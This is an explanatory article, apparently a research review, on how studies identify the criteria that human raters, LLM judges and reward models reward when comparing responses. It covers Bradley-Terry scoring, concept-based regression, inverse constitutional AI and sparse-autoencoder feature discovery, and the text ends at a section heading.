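# What human raters, language-model judges and reward models reward when they compare AI responses

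## What is a preference judgement, and what would explain it?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can answer a request in many ways. Most requests have no single correct answer to check against, so developers compare responses. An evaluator receives a prompt and two responses and picks the better one or scores each. *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences* (Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart, 2025) distinguishes three leading kinds of evaluator: people; language models prompted to act as judges (LLM judges); and reward models, which developers train on past choices to give any response a single numerical score. The outcome of each comparison goes into a dataset as a preference label, showing which response won but not why. To find the reasons, researchers look across many labels for the properties that make an evaluator more likely to choose a response.

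In an invented example, a user wants to get fit at home and owns no equipment. Response A is a short paragraph of advice to start with ten minutes a day, see a doctor first about any old injury, and add time once the routine is a habit. Response B is a weekly timetable with headings, sets and repetitions. It doesn't mention injuries. A human rater picks A. An LLM judge picks whichever response comes first. A reward model scores A at 2.1 and B at 2.9.

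A full explanation of the rater's choice would list the ways A and B differ (length, layout, specificity, caution, tone) and identify which differences affected the choice, in which direction and by how much. It would also predict what the rater would have chosen if A had given the same advice in B's layout. An explanation of the judge's choice would have to include the responses' positions on the page, which are not properties of the responses themselves. For the reward model, the explanation would identify what in B's text raised its score 0.8 above A's. Real evaluators disagree on pairs much like this one. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports two home-workout responses on which 19 LLM judges split 8 to 11.

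### How each kind of evaluator reaches a choice

A human rater usually works at a screen that shows a conversation and two candidate replies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on that training method, describes several such screens. Some take a single click, and others offer a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". An early project at the AI company Anthropic used an eight-step scale with no midpoint, so the rater could not declare a tie. For training, the developers then reduced the eight steps to two, so the label recorded which reply won but not by how much. On Arena, a public website once called Chatbot Arena, anyone can type a prompt, read replies from two unnamed models and vote. The site then reveals the models' names.

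Some "human preferences" are inferred from the votes of people who may never have compared the two responses. Calderon and colleagues take five of their eight datasets from the forum Reddit, where the chosen comment has at least 15 upvotes and at least twice as many as its rival. Whatever the source, Lambert points out that "chosen" means better than the alternative, so both responses may be wrong.

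An LLM judge is a language model given instructions for judging responses. Lambert prints the prompt from MT-Bench, an early test of chat models. It instructs the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, to ignore the order and length of the responses, to write a short explanation, and to finish with a verdict for A, for B or for a tie. LLM judges are prone to order effects, and in the comparisons that Calderon and colleagues ran, reordering the responses changed the verdict roughly 10 to 30 per cent of the time. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model of 2024, changed its verdict on 21 per cent of pairs when it answered directly and on 32 per cent when it reasoned in writing first. Some newer judges still have this problem. Cao and colleagues excluded two of their 21 judges for severe position bias before their main comparison. The usual precaution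 is to run every comparison twice, with the responses swapped the second time, and to record a tie if the two verdicts disagree.

A reward model compares nothing at the moment of use. It takes in a prompt with one response and returns a number. Developers typically build one from a language model by adding a small layer that turns the model's final internal state into a single score. The comparison comes in during training, through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula of 1952 for contests between pairs. It supposes that each item has a hidden strength p and that A beats B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If one writes each strength as e raised to the power of a score r, the fraction turns into

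P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and it maps zero to 0.5. In the workout case the gap is 2.1 − 2.9 = −0.8, and sigmoid(−0.8) is 0.31, so the reward model gives A a 31 per cent chance of winning. Scores of 102.1 and 102.9 would give the same probability, because only the gap matters. A single score of 2.9 therefore means little without another to compare it with.

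The training penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the response the rater chose, so it grows as that probability falls. The rater chose A, so the penalty here is −ln(0.31), about 1.17. If the two scores were swapped, it would be 0.37. Training adjusts the model to reduce this penalty across the whole dataset, which for this pair means raising A's score relative to B's. The procedure gives the model no information about why A won. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, warn that models may fit any signal that predicts the choice, whether or not developers intended it.

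### Why the criteria matter

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use raters' labels to train a reward model. The reward model then scores responses written by the chat model in training, and the algorithm shifts the chat model towards responses that scored well. If raters favour bulleted lists, the reward model can learn to score lists highly and the chat model can learn to write them. LLM judges can replace raters in providing the labels. They also do most automatic evaluation, where a developer wants thousands of comparisons without paying people to make them.

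Arena's votes go into a public leaderboard. The site again uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but it estimates one strength for each model instead of a score for each response, and it can add terms to adjust for style. LMArena, as the site called itself for a time, told users that their votes had already changed how developers train models and which models they release, though it has an interest in saying so. Still, a developer who wants a high place on the leaderboard has a strong incentive to find out what voters like, which may differ a good deal from what the developer would call quality.

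### Concepts, criteria and biases

A concept is a property of a response that a person can name in plain language, such as "gives sets and repetitions" or "refuses the request". A concept is a criterion of an evaluator if that evaluator's choices reward or penalise it. A concept's weight is the number a fitted model assigns to it for how strongly it predicts the choices.

Bias is harder to define because it depends on a standard. A bias is a criterion that affects the choice even though the evaluation's stated standard does not call for it. The MT-Bench prompt rules out length as a criterion, so a judge using that prompt has a length bias if it favours longer responses for their length alone. Arena asks voters only for the better response. A voter may favour headings and lists, but the word "better" does not settle whether that criterion is a bias. Even under the MT-Bench prompt, length bias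 is hard to separate from a legitimate preference, because the prompt also tells the judge to consider level of detail, and detail takes words. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes unintended biases as common in human feedback data, which presupposes that someone intended the data to follow a standard.

A local explanation covers one rater's decision about one pair, while a global explanation covers an evaluator's habits over many pairs. An evaluator may penalise refusals heavily in general, but that habit doesn't explain a choice in the workout pair, where neither response refuses. Habits may also hold only in some subjects. Calderon and colleagues found that a concept they call "concealment" was highly relevant to responses about safety but had little relevance to recipes, so they fitted a shared weight for each concept plus a correction for each domain.

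Explanations also differ in depth. Most of the research describes behaviour, meaning which responses an evaluator picks given how they differ. Cao and colleagues state that their weights describe the judge's behaviour, not its internal computation. Describing the computation would require examining the model's internals. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, a post on the forum LessWrong, attempts this for a reward model with seven billion parameters. It breaks the model's intermediate states into readable features and looks for those most responsible for raising or lowering the score. Human raters can't be examined this way. An LLM judge will explain its verdict if prompted, but the explanation is more output from the same model and may not name the properties that determined the verdict.

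### Logistic regression and AUC

Most studies of criteria rest on logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. The analyst first codes each concept as a difference between the responses: +1 if A shows more of it, −1 if B does, 0 if they are level. (Calderon and colleagues also try a finer coding, in which a language model grades each response from 1 to 7 and the analyst subtracts.) With two concepts the prediction is

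P(A chosen) = sigmoid(b + w1·d1 + w2·d2),

where d1 and d2 are the coded differences, w1 and w2 the weights, and b a constant that absorbs any general leaning towards the response in A's position. A computer finds the weights that make the evaluator's actual choices as probable as possible.

If the two concepts are specificity and caution about injuries, a few thousand choices by one evaluator might yield weights of 1.2 and 0.5, with b at zero. In the workout pair, B is more specific, so d1 is −1, and A is more cautious, so d2 is +1. The sum is −1.2 + 0.5 = −0.7, and sigmoid(−0.7) is 0.33, so the fitted model predicts that this evaluator will choose B about two times in three. If B had carried the same warning about injuries, the sum would have been −1.2 and A's chance 23 per cent, so caution raised A's chance by ten percentage points. That effect is a local explanation, while the weights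 1.2 and 0.5 are the global one. A second evaluator with weights of 0.4 and 1.0 could agree with the first about everything in the responses and still choose differently, because the same differences would then add up to +0.6 and give A a 65 per cent chance.

The formula closely resembles the reward model's. If a reward model's score were just a weighted sum of named concepts, the gap r(A) − r(B) would equal the sum in the example. Logistic regression on concepts is in effect a reward model small enough for a person to read, but it misses whatever the named concepts leave out.

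Weights are hard to interpret directly because the sigmoid is steep in the middle and flat at the ends. A weight of 1.2 raises a response's chance of being chosen from 50 to 77 per cent, but from 90 per cent only to 97. Movva and colleagues therefore also report a win-rate effect, the average change in the predicted chance of being chosen when a response shows more of a concept than its rival. They include the difference in word count in the same equation, so that a concept does not get a weight just because it tends to appear in longer responses. Even so, a weight shows only that a concept predicts the choices, not that it causes them. A concept on which the paired responses never differ cannot receive a weight, however much it matters to the evaluator.

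How far a set of weights can be trusted depends partly on how well the fitted model predicts choices that were not used to fit it. The common measure is AUC, short for "area under the curve". It compares every pair in which the evaluator chose A with every pair in which it chose B, and is the share of these comparisons in which the model gave A the higher probability in the pair that A won. Suppose the model gave A probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 in two pairs that A won, and 0.6 and 0.3 in two pairs that A lost. Of the four comparisons, only 0.4 against 0.6 is wrong, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

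People disagree with one another and with themselves, so no model should be expected to reach an AUC of 1 on preference data. It is more useful to compare a readable model with a strong predictor that need not be readable. Across five datasets, Movva and colleagues reached an average AUC of 0.672 with a short list of named features, against 0.766 for a reward model that they trained on the same kind of labels. The readable model thus recovers about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. That is a lot for a few plain-language properties per pair, but those properties still miss about a third of the predictable part of people's choices.

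### Why mathematics usually drops out

Many studies of criteria remove prompts that have an objectively correct answer. If one response solves an equation and the other gets it wrong, an evaluator that can tell the difference will mostly choose the correct one, so the pair reveals little about which tone or layout it prefers. Developers use this predictability when they build training data for mathematics. Lambert explains that they can create preference pairs without a rater by labelling a correct solution as chosen and an incorrect one as rejected.

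Movva and colleagues filter out mathematics and coding questions for this reason and for a technical one. Their method represents each response as an embedding, a long list of numbers that captures what a text is about but is unlikely to capture whether a proof is valid. On prompts where correctness decides the preference, the regression would have no measure of correctness and might attribute its effect to a correlated feature, such as length. They keep borderline prompts.

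The filter is common but has exceptions. Calderon and colleagues keep a domain of software questions, with labels from votes on the programming site StackOverflow. Cao and colleagues include pairs whose labels come from benchmark criteria, arguing that a response with the right final answer may still be harder to read or less complete in its reasoning than the other response. They also caution that disagreement between evaluators does not by itself make a question a matter of taste, because external evidence may show that one side is wrong about a verifiable claim.

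## How can criteria be found by naming candidates and fitting weights?

A regression can weigh only the concepts an analyst puts into it, so the analyst first needs a list of candidates. The simplest method is to write the list by hand. In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) listed 29 properties that a response might have and measured how well they predicted the choices of people and of 32 language models. Other researchers have used language models to write the list, since these can propose hundreds of candidates after reading the labelled pairs.

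### Twenty-nine properties written by hand

Li and colleagues took their pairs from Arena. They dropped ties and multi-turn conversations, then sampled 5,240 pairs so that the most common kinds of request would not dominate the sample. They distinguished ten kinds, including code, creative writing and advice, and kept unsafe requests as a separate group.

Of the 29 properties, 21 could apply to any response, such as "friendly", "well formatted", "lengthy" and "admit limits". Five depended on the request. For example, a response can support the user's opinion only if the user has expressed one. The other three counted minor, moderate and severe errors. GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, annotated the responses, mostly with ratings from 0 to 3. For nearly all the general properties, the researchers left out the user's request because they found that including it disturbed the ratings.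 When checking for errors, the model was given a reference answer it had generated separately. A program measured length by counting words.

A program then compared the two ratings in each pair and recorded +1, 0 or −1 for each property. Li and colleagues also tried the quicker method of asking GPT-4-Turbo directly which response showed more of a property, but its answers included slight differences on too many properties for a reliable analysis.

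The data already included the human choices. To get a language model's choice, the researchers asked it which response was better and recorded the probabilities it assigned to "A" and "B" as the next word. They did this with the responses in both orders and averaged the log-probabilities. This gives a choice for every pair and cancels much of the effect of order, but it requires access to the probabilities, which ruled out the Claude and Gemini models.

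Li and colleagues fitted a separate logistic regression for each evaluator and each kind of request. Most of these regressions estimated 29 weights from about 400 pairs, few enough for chance patterns to produce large weights. To guard against that, the researchers used Bayesian regression, which first assumes that each weight is probably close to zero and as likely to be positive as negative, then estimates a larger weight only if there is evidence for it in the data. They reported each weight w as sigmoid(w), the chance that a response wins if it is better on that one property and equal on all the others.

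For most evaluators, the fitted models reproduced about 80 per cent of the choices. Four of the researchers also checked GPT-4-Turbo's annotations and agreed with 93 per cent of its ratings on general properties and 85 per cent of the errors it reported. They were deciding whether to accept existing annotations, which is an easier test than rating the responses themselves first and then comparing.

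The weakness of this method is that researchers must choose the candidate criteria in advance. Suppose that people with legal questions favour responses that send them to a lawyer. None of the 29 properties records this directly, so the analysis would either miss the preference or give weight to a property that often accompanies it, perhaps "admit limits". Calderon and colleagues add that a list written by researchers may bias the analysis towards what those researchers already expected. Li and colleagues found the properties laborious to design and suggested automatic discovery as an improvement. Lists have since grown, to 87 attributes in the work of Cao and colleagues, but an analyst still can't find a criterion that isn't on the list.

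### Principles proposed by a language model

In constitutional AI, a training method, a language model judges responses by a set of written principles called a constitution. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (ICAI for short) runs the process backwards. It starts with preference labels and looks for a short constitution that would let a language model reproduce them. Formally, the task is to find the constitution c, with at most n principles, that maximises

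agreement(original labels, labels given by a language model following c),

where agreement is the share of pairs on which the two sets of labels match.

The procedure first shows a language model one pair and its label and asks for principles that would explain the choice. The principles are instructions, such as "select the more polite output". Different prompts produce different kinds of principles, so ICAI uses two prompts by default and asks for several principles each time. Because the model sees one pair at a time, it often repeats the same idea in slightly different words. To merge the duplicates, ICAI embeds the principles, groups the embeddings into a preset number of clusters, and keeps one principle at random from each.

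A language model then rereads each pair and marks whether each surviving principle favours the first response, favours the second or does not apply. A program compares these votes with the labels. ICAI discards principles that apply to fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs or do not help to reproduce the labels. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top n.

In the workout example, where the rater chose the short and cautious response A, a language model might propose both "select the response that warns about injuries" and "select the shorter response". Either would explain the choice, so this pair alone can't show which is better. Suppose that, over 1,000 pairs, the injury principle applies to 200 and matches the rater's choice on 130, for a net score of +60. The brevity principle applies to 950 and matches on 430, for a net score of −90. ICAI would keep the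 first and drop the second. When the researchers removed both the testing and the filtering, performance dropped on every dataset, by more than when they removed any other part of the method.

They first tried ICAI on 30 artificial pairs built from three arbitrary rules, such as a preference for cats over dogs, and the constitutions often came close to the rules. A harder trial used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs, each labelled by four people. They reversed the labels so that a language model's usual preferences would mostly give the wrong answer, then generated constitutions from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others. OpenAI's GPT-4o agreed with 27 per cent of the reversed labels without a constitution and 66 per cent with one. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions.

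The constitution brought no gain on the original labels because GPT-4o already agreed with most of them. This makes the method hard to check on ordinary data, since high agreement is weak evidence that the principles in the prompt are the right ones if the model would have reproduced the labels without them. *Inverse Constitutional AI* also acknowledges that several different constitutions may fit the same labels equally well.

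Later variants mostly try to make the principles less specific to single pairs. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) changes the first prompt to ask for more general principles and, in a second version, has the language model read three pairs together. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) replaces the random pick from each cluster with a summary of the five principles nearest its centre. No variant is clearly best. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) compared ICAI with five other sources of written criteria, four of which also extract them from preference labels. Each of the six scored highest on at least one measure of quality, but none did on all of them.

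### What a list of principles leaves open

A constitution does not include a rule for resolving conflicts between its principles. If it favours both politeness and concision, and one response is more polite while the other is more concise, the language model applying it has to decide which quality matters more. The net scores rank the principles but do not provide a rule for combining them.

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) applied the same ICAI principles in two ways, either by giving the whole list to an LLM judge or by taking a majority vote across the principles. The two methods agreed on only 73 per cent of pairs. The judge matched 64.5 per cent of the original labels and the majority vote matched 60.7 per cent, so some of the judge's accuracy came from decisions that the written list did not contain.

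The principles' wording was also open to interpretation. When two language models both judged that a principle applied to a pair, they agreed on which response it favoured 73 per cent of the time, compared with about 81 per cent within a single model. Clifford and colleagues then discarded weak principles early and had a language model rewrite middling ones after showing it cases where they had succeeded and failed. With the improved principles, the majority vote reached 64.6 per cent, compared with 65.5 for the judge, and the two agreed on 78 per cent of pairs. An explicit rule can therefore do nearly as well as a judge's unstated weighing, at least if the principles are good. But a simple majority gives every principle the same weight, which is probably not how people choose.

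One response to the problem is to report each principle separately instead of combining them. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a software toolkit that does this, whose developers include four of the five researchers behind ICAI. The toolkit can use ICAI to generate traits, but most of the published results use a curated list so that results can be compared across datasets. The list draws partly on traits that automatic methods had found earlier. For each trait, a language model marks which response in a pair shows more of it, and the toolkit compares these marks with the human choices.

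The resulting number, called strength, is Cohen's kappa multiplied by relevance. Relevance is the share of pairs in which one response shows more of the trait. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance. It is 0 when two sets of labels agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The toolkit uses an assumed chance agreement of 50 per cent, so kappa is twice the observed agreement minus one. A trait that applies to half the pairs and matches the human choice in 60 per cent of those has a kappa of 0.2 and a strength of 0.1. If tied votes are ignored, strength equals matches minus mismatches, divided by the number of pairs, which is ICAI's net score per pair.

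In 10,000 English Arena conversations collected in mid-2024, structured formatting had the highest strength at 0.17, followed by verbosity at 0.16. A strength of 0.17 means that formatting agreed with the vote in only 17 more pairs per hundred than it disagreed with. Findeis and colleagues also examined MultiPref, in which experts, non-experts and GPT-4-Turbo labelled the same 10,000 pairs. The three groups favoured similar traits, but the strengths were generally lowest for the experts and highest for GPT-4-Turbo. The researchers suggest that the AI labels may follow simpler rules of thumb, which a list of traits can capture more easily.

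The toolkit can describe a model as well as a set of votes, if one marks that model's response in each pair instead of the response the human chose. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 Maverick existed in two versions, a public one and an experimental one that appeared on Arena. Findeis and colleagues compared the two versions' answers to the same prompts. The Arena version's answers were longer and more heavily formatted in almost every pair, with a strength of 0.97 for verbosity and 0.96 for bold and italic text. Arena's voters had also favoured verbosity and formatting most in the 2024 data.

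Measuring traits separately can count the same votes twice. Long responses tend to have more headings and lists, so the Arena strengths of 0.17 and 0.16 may partly overlap. A regression that includes both traits can estimate how much each adds when the other is held constant. It also provides weights for combining the traits, which a constitution lacks. *Inverse Constitutional AI* mentions regression weights as a promising extension.

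### From 624 concepts to numbers

Calderon and colleagues (EMNLP, November 2025) combine automatic concept discovery with a regression. They use 800 pairs from each of eight domains, half for discovering concepts and half for fitting and testing. Five domains come from Reddit and cover general questions, travel, food, law, and book and film recommendations. The other three are software questions from StackOverflow, the safety dataset PKU, and the general dataset UltraFeedback. The study calls all these preferences human, but GPT-4 supplied those in UltraFeedback, which make up one eighth of the data.

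The selection of pairs also limits what we can learn from the labels. In the Reddit and StackOverflow domains, the chosen response had to appear later in the thread than its rival, so a head start can't explain its extra votes. The two responses also had to be similar in length. This removes length as a confounder, but it leaves six of the eight domains with little information about whether people prefer longer answers.

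Calderon and colleagues show Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, five pairs at a time, usually from the same subject or kind of task, and ask it for ten concepts that might explain the choices. ICAI shows a language model only one pair at a time. A batch of five legal questions about housing, for example, should suggest concepts broader than the details of one dispute but narrower than "quality". They ran 300 such batches per domain. Early trials kept producing the same general concepts, especially "helpfulness", so they set aside ten of these as a fixed list and, in half the batches, told the model to propose others.

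This produced up to 3,000 proposals per domain. To remove duplicates, a program first flagged concepts whose names shared a word stem, such as "relevance" and "relevancy", and a language model then decided whether they meant the same thing. This left 624 concepts. Calderon and colleagues call 75 of them shared, because they turned up in at least half of the domains, and treat the others as specific to the domains where they arose. For example, food has "recipe modification", and law has "referral appropriateness", which is close to the advice to see a lawyer that could not be recorded with the 29 properties.

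The stem rule misses some near-synonyms. "Helpfulness" and "usefulness" share no stem, so the program never flagged them, and both appear among the leading concepts for several judges. A regression has trouble dividing weight between two concepts that nearly always favor the same response, so their weights are better read together than used to decide which concept influences a judge more.

The researchers also tried discovery with labels from Gemini 1.5 Flash instead of human labels, and the vast majority of the concepts overlapped with those found from human labels. They suspect that the language model doing the discovery largely ignores the label and describes how the responses differ. If so, the discovery step finds differences between responses, and only the regression shows which of them an evaluator rewards.

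Before the regression, Gemini 1.5 Pro codes every pair of responses on the concepts it classifies as relevant to the request. All other concepts get a zero. The comparative coding records +1, 0 or −1. The model compares each pair in both orders, and contradictory results count as 0. The score coding subtracts one response's grade from the other's and so keeps the size of the gap. Grades of 6 and 4 for clarity, for example, give 2 instead of 1.

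Six students coded 40 pairs on ten concepts each to check the model's work. Their agreement with one another was low, with an average kappa of 0.27. The model's agreement with the majority of the students was slightly higher, at 0.33. In a statistical test, the model's codes were at least as close to the majority as an individual student's 85 per cent of the time. The model can therefore stand in for a student, but students disagree a good deal about which of two responses shows more authority or depth, and that noise enters the regression whether a student or the model does the coding.

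### A shared weight and a correction for each domain

In the regression of Calderon and colleagues, the weights in domain d are b + s_d, where b is the list of shared weights and s_d the list of corrections for that domain. Concepts outside the shared 75 have a b of zero. The computer looks for the b and s_d that minimise

Σ_d [ Σ_i ℓ(y_i, (b + s_d)·x_i) + α Σ_i ℓ(y_i, b·x_i) ] + λ_b ‖b‖₁ + λ_s Σ_d ‖s_d‖₁.

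Here x_i is the list of codes for pair i, and y_i is +1 if the evaluator chose the first response and −1 if it chose the second. The dot means multiplying each code by its weight and adding the results. The function ℓ(y, z) = ln(1 + e^(−yz)) is the penalty from reward-model training in another notation.

The first term inside the brackets is therefore an ordinary logistic regression for each domain, with full weights b + s_d. It depends only on that sum, so it doesn't determine how to split the weights between b and s_d. Suppose the right weight for clarity is 0.14 in travel and 0.08 in the other seven domains. Setting b to 0.08 and adding a correction of 0.06 for travel gives the same predictions as setting b to zero and putting each domain's full weight in its correction. But with b at zero, the model would give clarity no weight in a ninth domain.

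The second term in the brackets addresses this by predicting every choice again from the shared weights b alone and adding those errors to the total. Setting b to zero now adds error, because the shared weights would then give each response in a pair a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. The constant α sets how much these errors count relative to errors made with the full weights. Calderon and colleagues set it to one eighth.

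The last two terms penalise the size of the weights. ‖b‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in b, and the constants λ_b and λ_s set how heavily each unit is penalised. If the two constants are equal, the penalty in the clarity example is 0.08 + 0.06 = 0.14 times their value with a shared weight, and 0.14 + 7 × 0.08 = 0.70 times their value without one. The penalty favours recording a common effect once. It also sets many weights to exactly zero, which keeps the explanation short. It has the same mathematical form as Li and colleagues' Bayesian assumption that weights are probably small, but they averaged over many plausible sets of weights, so their weights are rarely exactly zero.

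The researchers include every training pair twice, the second time with the responses in reverse order and the signs of all codes and the label flipped. This removes any effect of which response comes first, so the formula needs no constant for position.

Calderon and colleagues tested whether the extra shared term improves accuracy by comparing the full model with a version that lacks it, over twelve evaluators. On familiar domains, the term made almost no difference, with accuracy at 78.4 per cent with it and 78.3 without. On a domain left out of the training, where only b is available, it raised average accuracy from 75.9 to 77.2 per cent. A regression on the shared concepts alone did almost as well, at 77.0 per cent.

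The domain corrections mattered most for the human labels, where the full model reached 65.5 per cent on familiar domains and the shared-only regression reached 62.3. For every other evaluator, the corrections added about one point at most. People may have more varied criteria than language models do. But the difference may also arise because the human labels come from different groups, such as cooks on Reddit and programmers on StackOverflow, while each judge is the same model in every domain.

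The length of the explanation depends on the penalties. When the researchers raised λ_b step by step, the number of shared concepts with a non-zero weight for human labels fell from 52 to 6. They report that the leading concepts stayed roughly the same. A concept's absence from the list is weak evidence that it doesn't matter, since a lower penalty might bring it back.

### Reading a weight as a lift

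Calderon and colleagues report each weight as a "lift", the percentage by which one more unit of a concept raises the predicted chance of being chosen. Let z be the weighted sum for a pair and w the concept's weight, b + s. One more unit moves the probability from sigmoid(z) to sigmoid(z + w). For small w, the change is close to w times the slope of the sigmoid, which is sigmoid(z) × (1 − sigmoid(z)). Dividing by the starting probability gives the relative increase, (1 − sigmoid(z)) × w. Since the data contain every pair in both orders, the average of sigmoid(z) is one half, and the average lift in per cent is

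lift = 100 × 0.5 × w = 50(b + s).

If the shared weight b is 0.08 and the domain weight s is 0.06, the lift is 50 × 0.14 = 7 per cent, with 4 from the shared weight and 3 from the domain. This increase is relative, so a 50 per cent chance becomes 53.5 per cent, not 57. Li and colleagues would report the same combined weight as sigmoid(0.14), which is also 53.5 per cent. The two studies therefore describe the same kind of effect on different scales, and a lift of 7 per cent is equivalent to a "degree of preference" of 53.5 per cent.

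The formula gives an average, and a response that already has an 80 per cent chance gains less, rising to only about 82 per cent. The meaning of a unit also depends on the coding. In the comparative coding, a unit is the step from equal to better. In the score coding, which Calderon and colleagues use for their published comparison of concepts, it is one point on the 1-to-7 scale, so three points of extra clarity at a weight of 0.14 would raise an even chance to about 60 per cent.

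All the weights in their models are below 0.25 in size, so a one-unit difference in any concept's score moves an even chance to 56 per cent at most. A confident prediction therefore requires several concepts that favour the same response, or large differences in score.

### How well the weights predict

The following accuracies use the comparative coding. For familiar domains, Calderon and colleagues averaged accuracy over 25 random splits into 2,800 training pairs and 400 test pairs. For new domains, they trained on seven domains and tested on the eighth. All the automated evaluators are models from 2024.

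| Evaluator | Accuracy on familiar domains (%) | Accuracy on a new domain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels, with UltraFeedback | 65.5 | 62.9 |
| QRM, a reward model | 69.6 | 68.9 |
| Skywork, a reward model | 69.7 | 69.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, shown ten examples | 78.2 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 80.0 | 79.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.6 | 79.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, reasoning in writing first | 85.0 | 82.5 |

Other predictors did little better on the human labels. The best of them, a majority vote over eight differently prompted copies of Gemini 1.5 Flash, reached 66.0 per cent, the same as the concept model with the score coding. A language model that the researchers trained on the same labels reached 65.8. Because such different methods all reached about the same level, much of the shortfall probably comes from the labels, which are mostly votes by strangers on a forum. Without UltraFeedback, the average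 of the other seven domains is slightly lower, at 64.6.

LLM judges appear far more predictable, at 78 to 85 per cent, but the comparison is biased in their favour. Calderon and colleagues removed every pair on which a judge changed its verdict when the responses were swapped, but did not filter the human labels this way. The removed pairs are presumably the judges' closest calls, and for some judges they make up a fifth or more of the data. It may also help that a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, coded the concepts, and the codes predict its own choices best. Still, Findeis and colleagues, who used a different language model as annotator, also found that their traits explain GPT-4-Turbo's labels better than people's.

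The reward models are the most informative case because they always give the same text the same score. Inconsistency therefore can't explain why the concepts mispredict three in ten of their choices. Some of those errors will involve pairs with nearly equal scores, which count as much as any other pair. Others may come from noisy coding, or from effects that a weighted sum can't express, such as a concept that matters only when another is present. The rest would have to come from properties that Gemini 1.5 Pro never named. When asked why one response beat another, it kept answering "helpfulness" until the researchers told it to stop, and a reward model may respond to features of a text that nobody would give as a reason.

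## How can criteria be found without naming them first?

When asked for reasons, a language model tends to give familiar ones. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva et al.) instead finds the recurring differences between responses first and names them afterwards. A small neural network picks out patterns in how paired responses differ, and a language model describes each pattern in words. A regression then uses the raters' choices for the first time, to estimate which patterns predict them.

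### Subtracting one response from the other

Movva and colleagues start from the embeddings of the two responses. A small OpenAI model produces 1,536 numbers for each response, and the researchers subtract one list from the other:

e_Δ = e_A − e_B.

In the workout pair, both responses are about exercising at home, so subtracting one embedding from the other cancels much of the information about the subject. The difference mostly reflects that one response is a timetable and the other a cautious paragraph. Swapping the responses reverses the sign of every number in the difference. Placing the two embeddings end to end instead of subtracting them predicted the choices less well.

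This calculation leaves out the prompt. Adding the prompt's embedding, with or without terms for how prompt and response interact, raised AUC by less than 0.01 on average. Movva and colleagues suspect this is because responses tend to reveal the request. For example, a response that plans a trip to Rome for under $1,000 reveals both the destination and the budget. The gain was larger on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness, where the interaction terms raised AUC from 0.647 to 0.674.

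### Thirty-two features, about four at a time

The 1,536 differences hold plenty of information, but a reader can't interpret them one by one. A sparse autoencoder re-describes them as a few active features. Its encoder computes 32 feature values and sets the weakest to zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild the original differences from the rest:

z = keep-strongest(W·e_Δ + b), ê_Δ = V·z + c.

Training adjusts the numbers in W, V, b and c to bring ê_Δ as close as possible to e_Δ. Only four of the 32 values in z can be nonzero per pair, on average. This limit applies to a whole batch, so the network keeps the 400 strongest values in a batch of 100 pairs. A pair of responses that differ in many ways might use seven of these values, and a nearly identical pair might use one.

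This limit helps make the features readable. Suppose that the two responses in a pair usually differ in specificity, s, or caution, c, but not both. The network could store s and c, or s + c and s − c, which carry the same information. For a pair that differs only in specificity, storing s and c takes one non-zero value, while storing the sum and difference takes two. The limit therefore favours s and c, which are also easier to name.

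Movva and colleagues adapted sparse autoencoders to paired responses by allowing negative values. Most sparse autoencoders don't allow them, so a zero could mean either that neither response uses emojis or that B uses more of them. In practice, the network learned many concepts twice, once for each direction. With negative values, a single feature can cover both directions, so that +2 means more of the feature in A and −2 means more in B. The training also requires the first eight features to reconstruct the differences as well as they can on their own, which encourages a mixture of broad and fine features.

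Researchers who use sparse autoencoders to study the inside of a language model often need tens of thousands of features. Here, going from 32 to 128 features did not improve predictions of which response was chosen, and it reduced the share of features that were both distinct and nameable. Using 32 is still a judgement call, because on one dataset, Community Alignment, the larger network produced 72 distinct, nameable features, compared with 24 from the smaller one.

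### Putting a name to a feature

To name a feature, the researchers take five response pairs from the top 5 per cent of its values and ask GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, which single property separates response A from response B in all five. They tell it to name something concrete and not to use descriptions such as "is helpful". They repeat this with other strong examples until they have five candidate names.

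Movva and colleagues then test each name on 300 pairs that GPT-5 was not shown when it proposed the name. They draw these pairs at random from all those where the feature is active, including those where it is only weakly active. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, reads the name and marks which response shows more of the property, with +1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for neither. The name's fidelity is the correlation between these marks and the feature's values. They keep the candidate name with the highest fidelity, and drop the feature if even that correlation could easily be due to chance.

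A name can pass the test with a fairly weak correlation, about 0.18 with 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features. Average fidelity was 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match, though marks with only three possible values can't perfectly match a feature that varies continuously. A name that passes is related to its feature but may describe only part of it. Movva and colleagues call the descriptions a starting point and recommend reading pairs from across a feature's range.

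The same naming procedure produced fewer names that passed when it was run without the sparse autoencoder. Averaged over seven datasets, 19.6 of the sparse autoencoder's features received a name that passed. One alternative was principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds the directions along which data vary most but does not limit how many are active at once. An average of 4.9 of the 32 PCA directions received a name that passed. Using the 32 embedding numbers that varied most gave 12.7.

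### What the responses allow a dataset to measure

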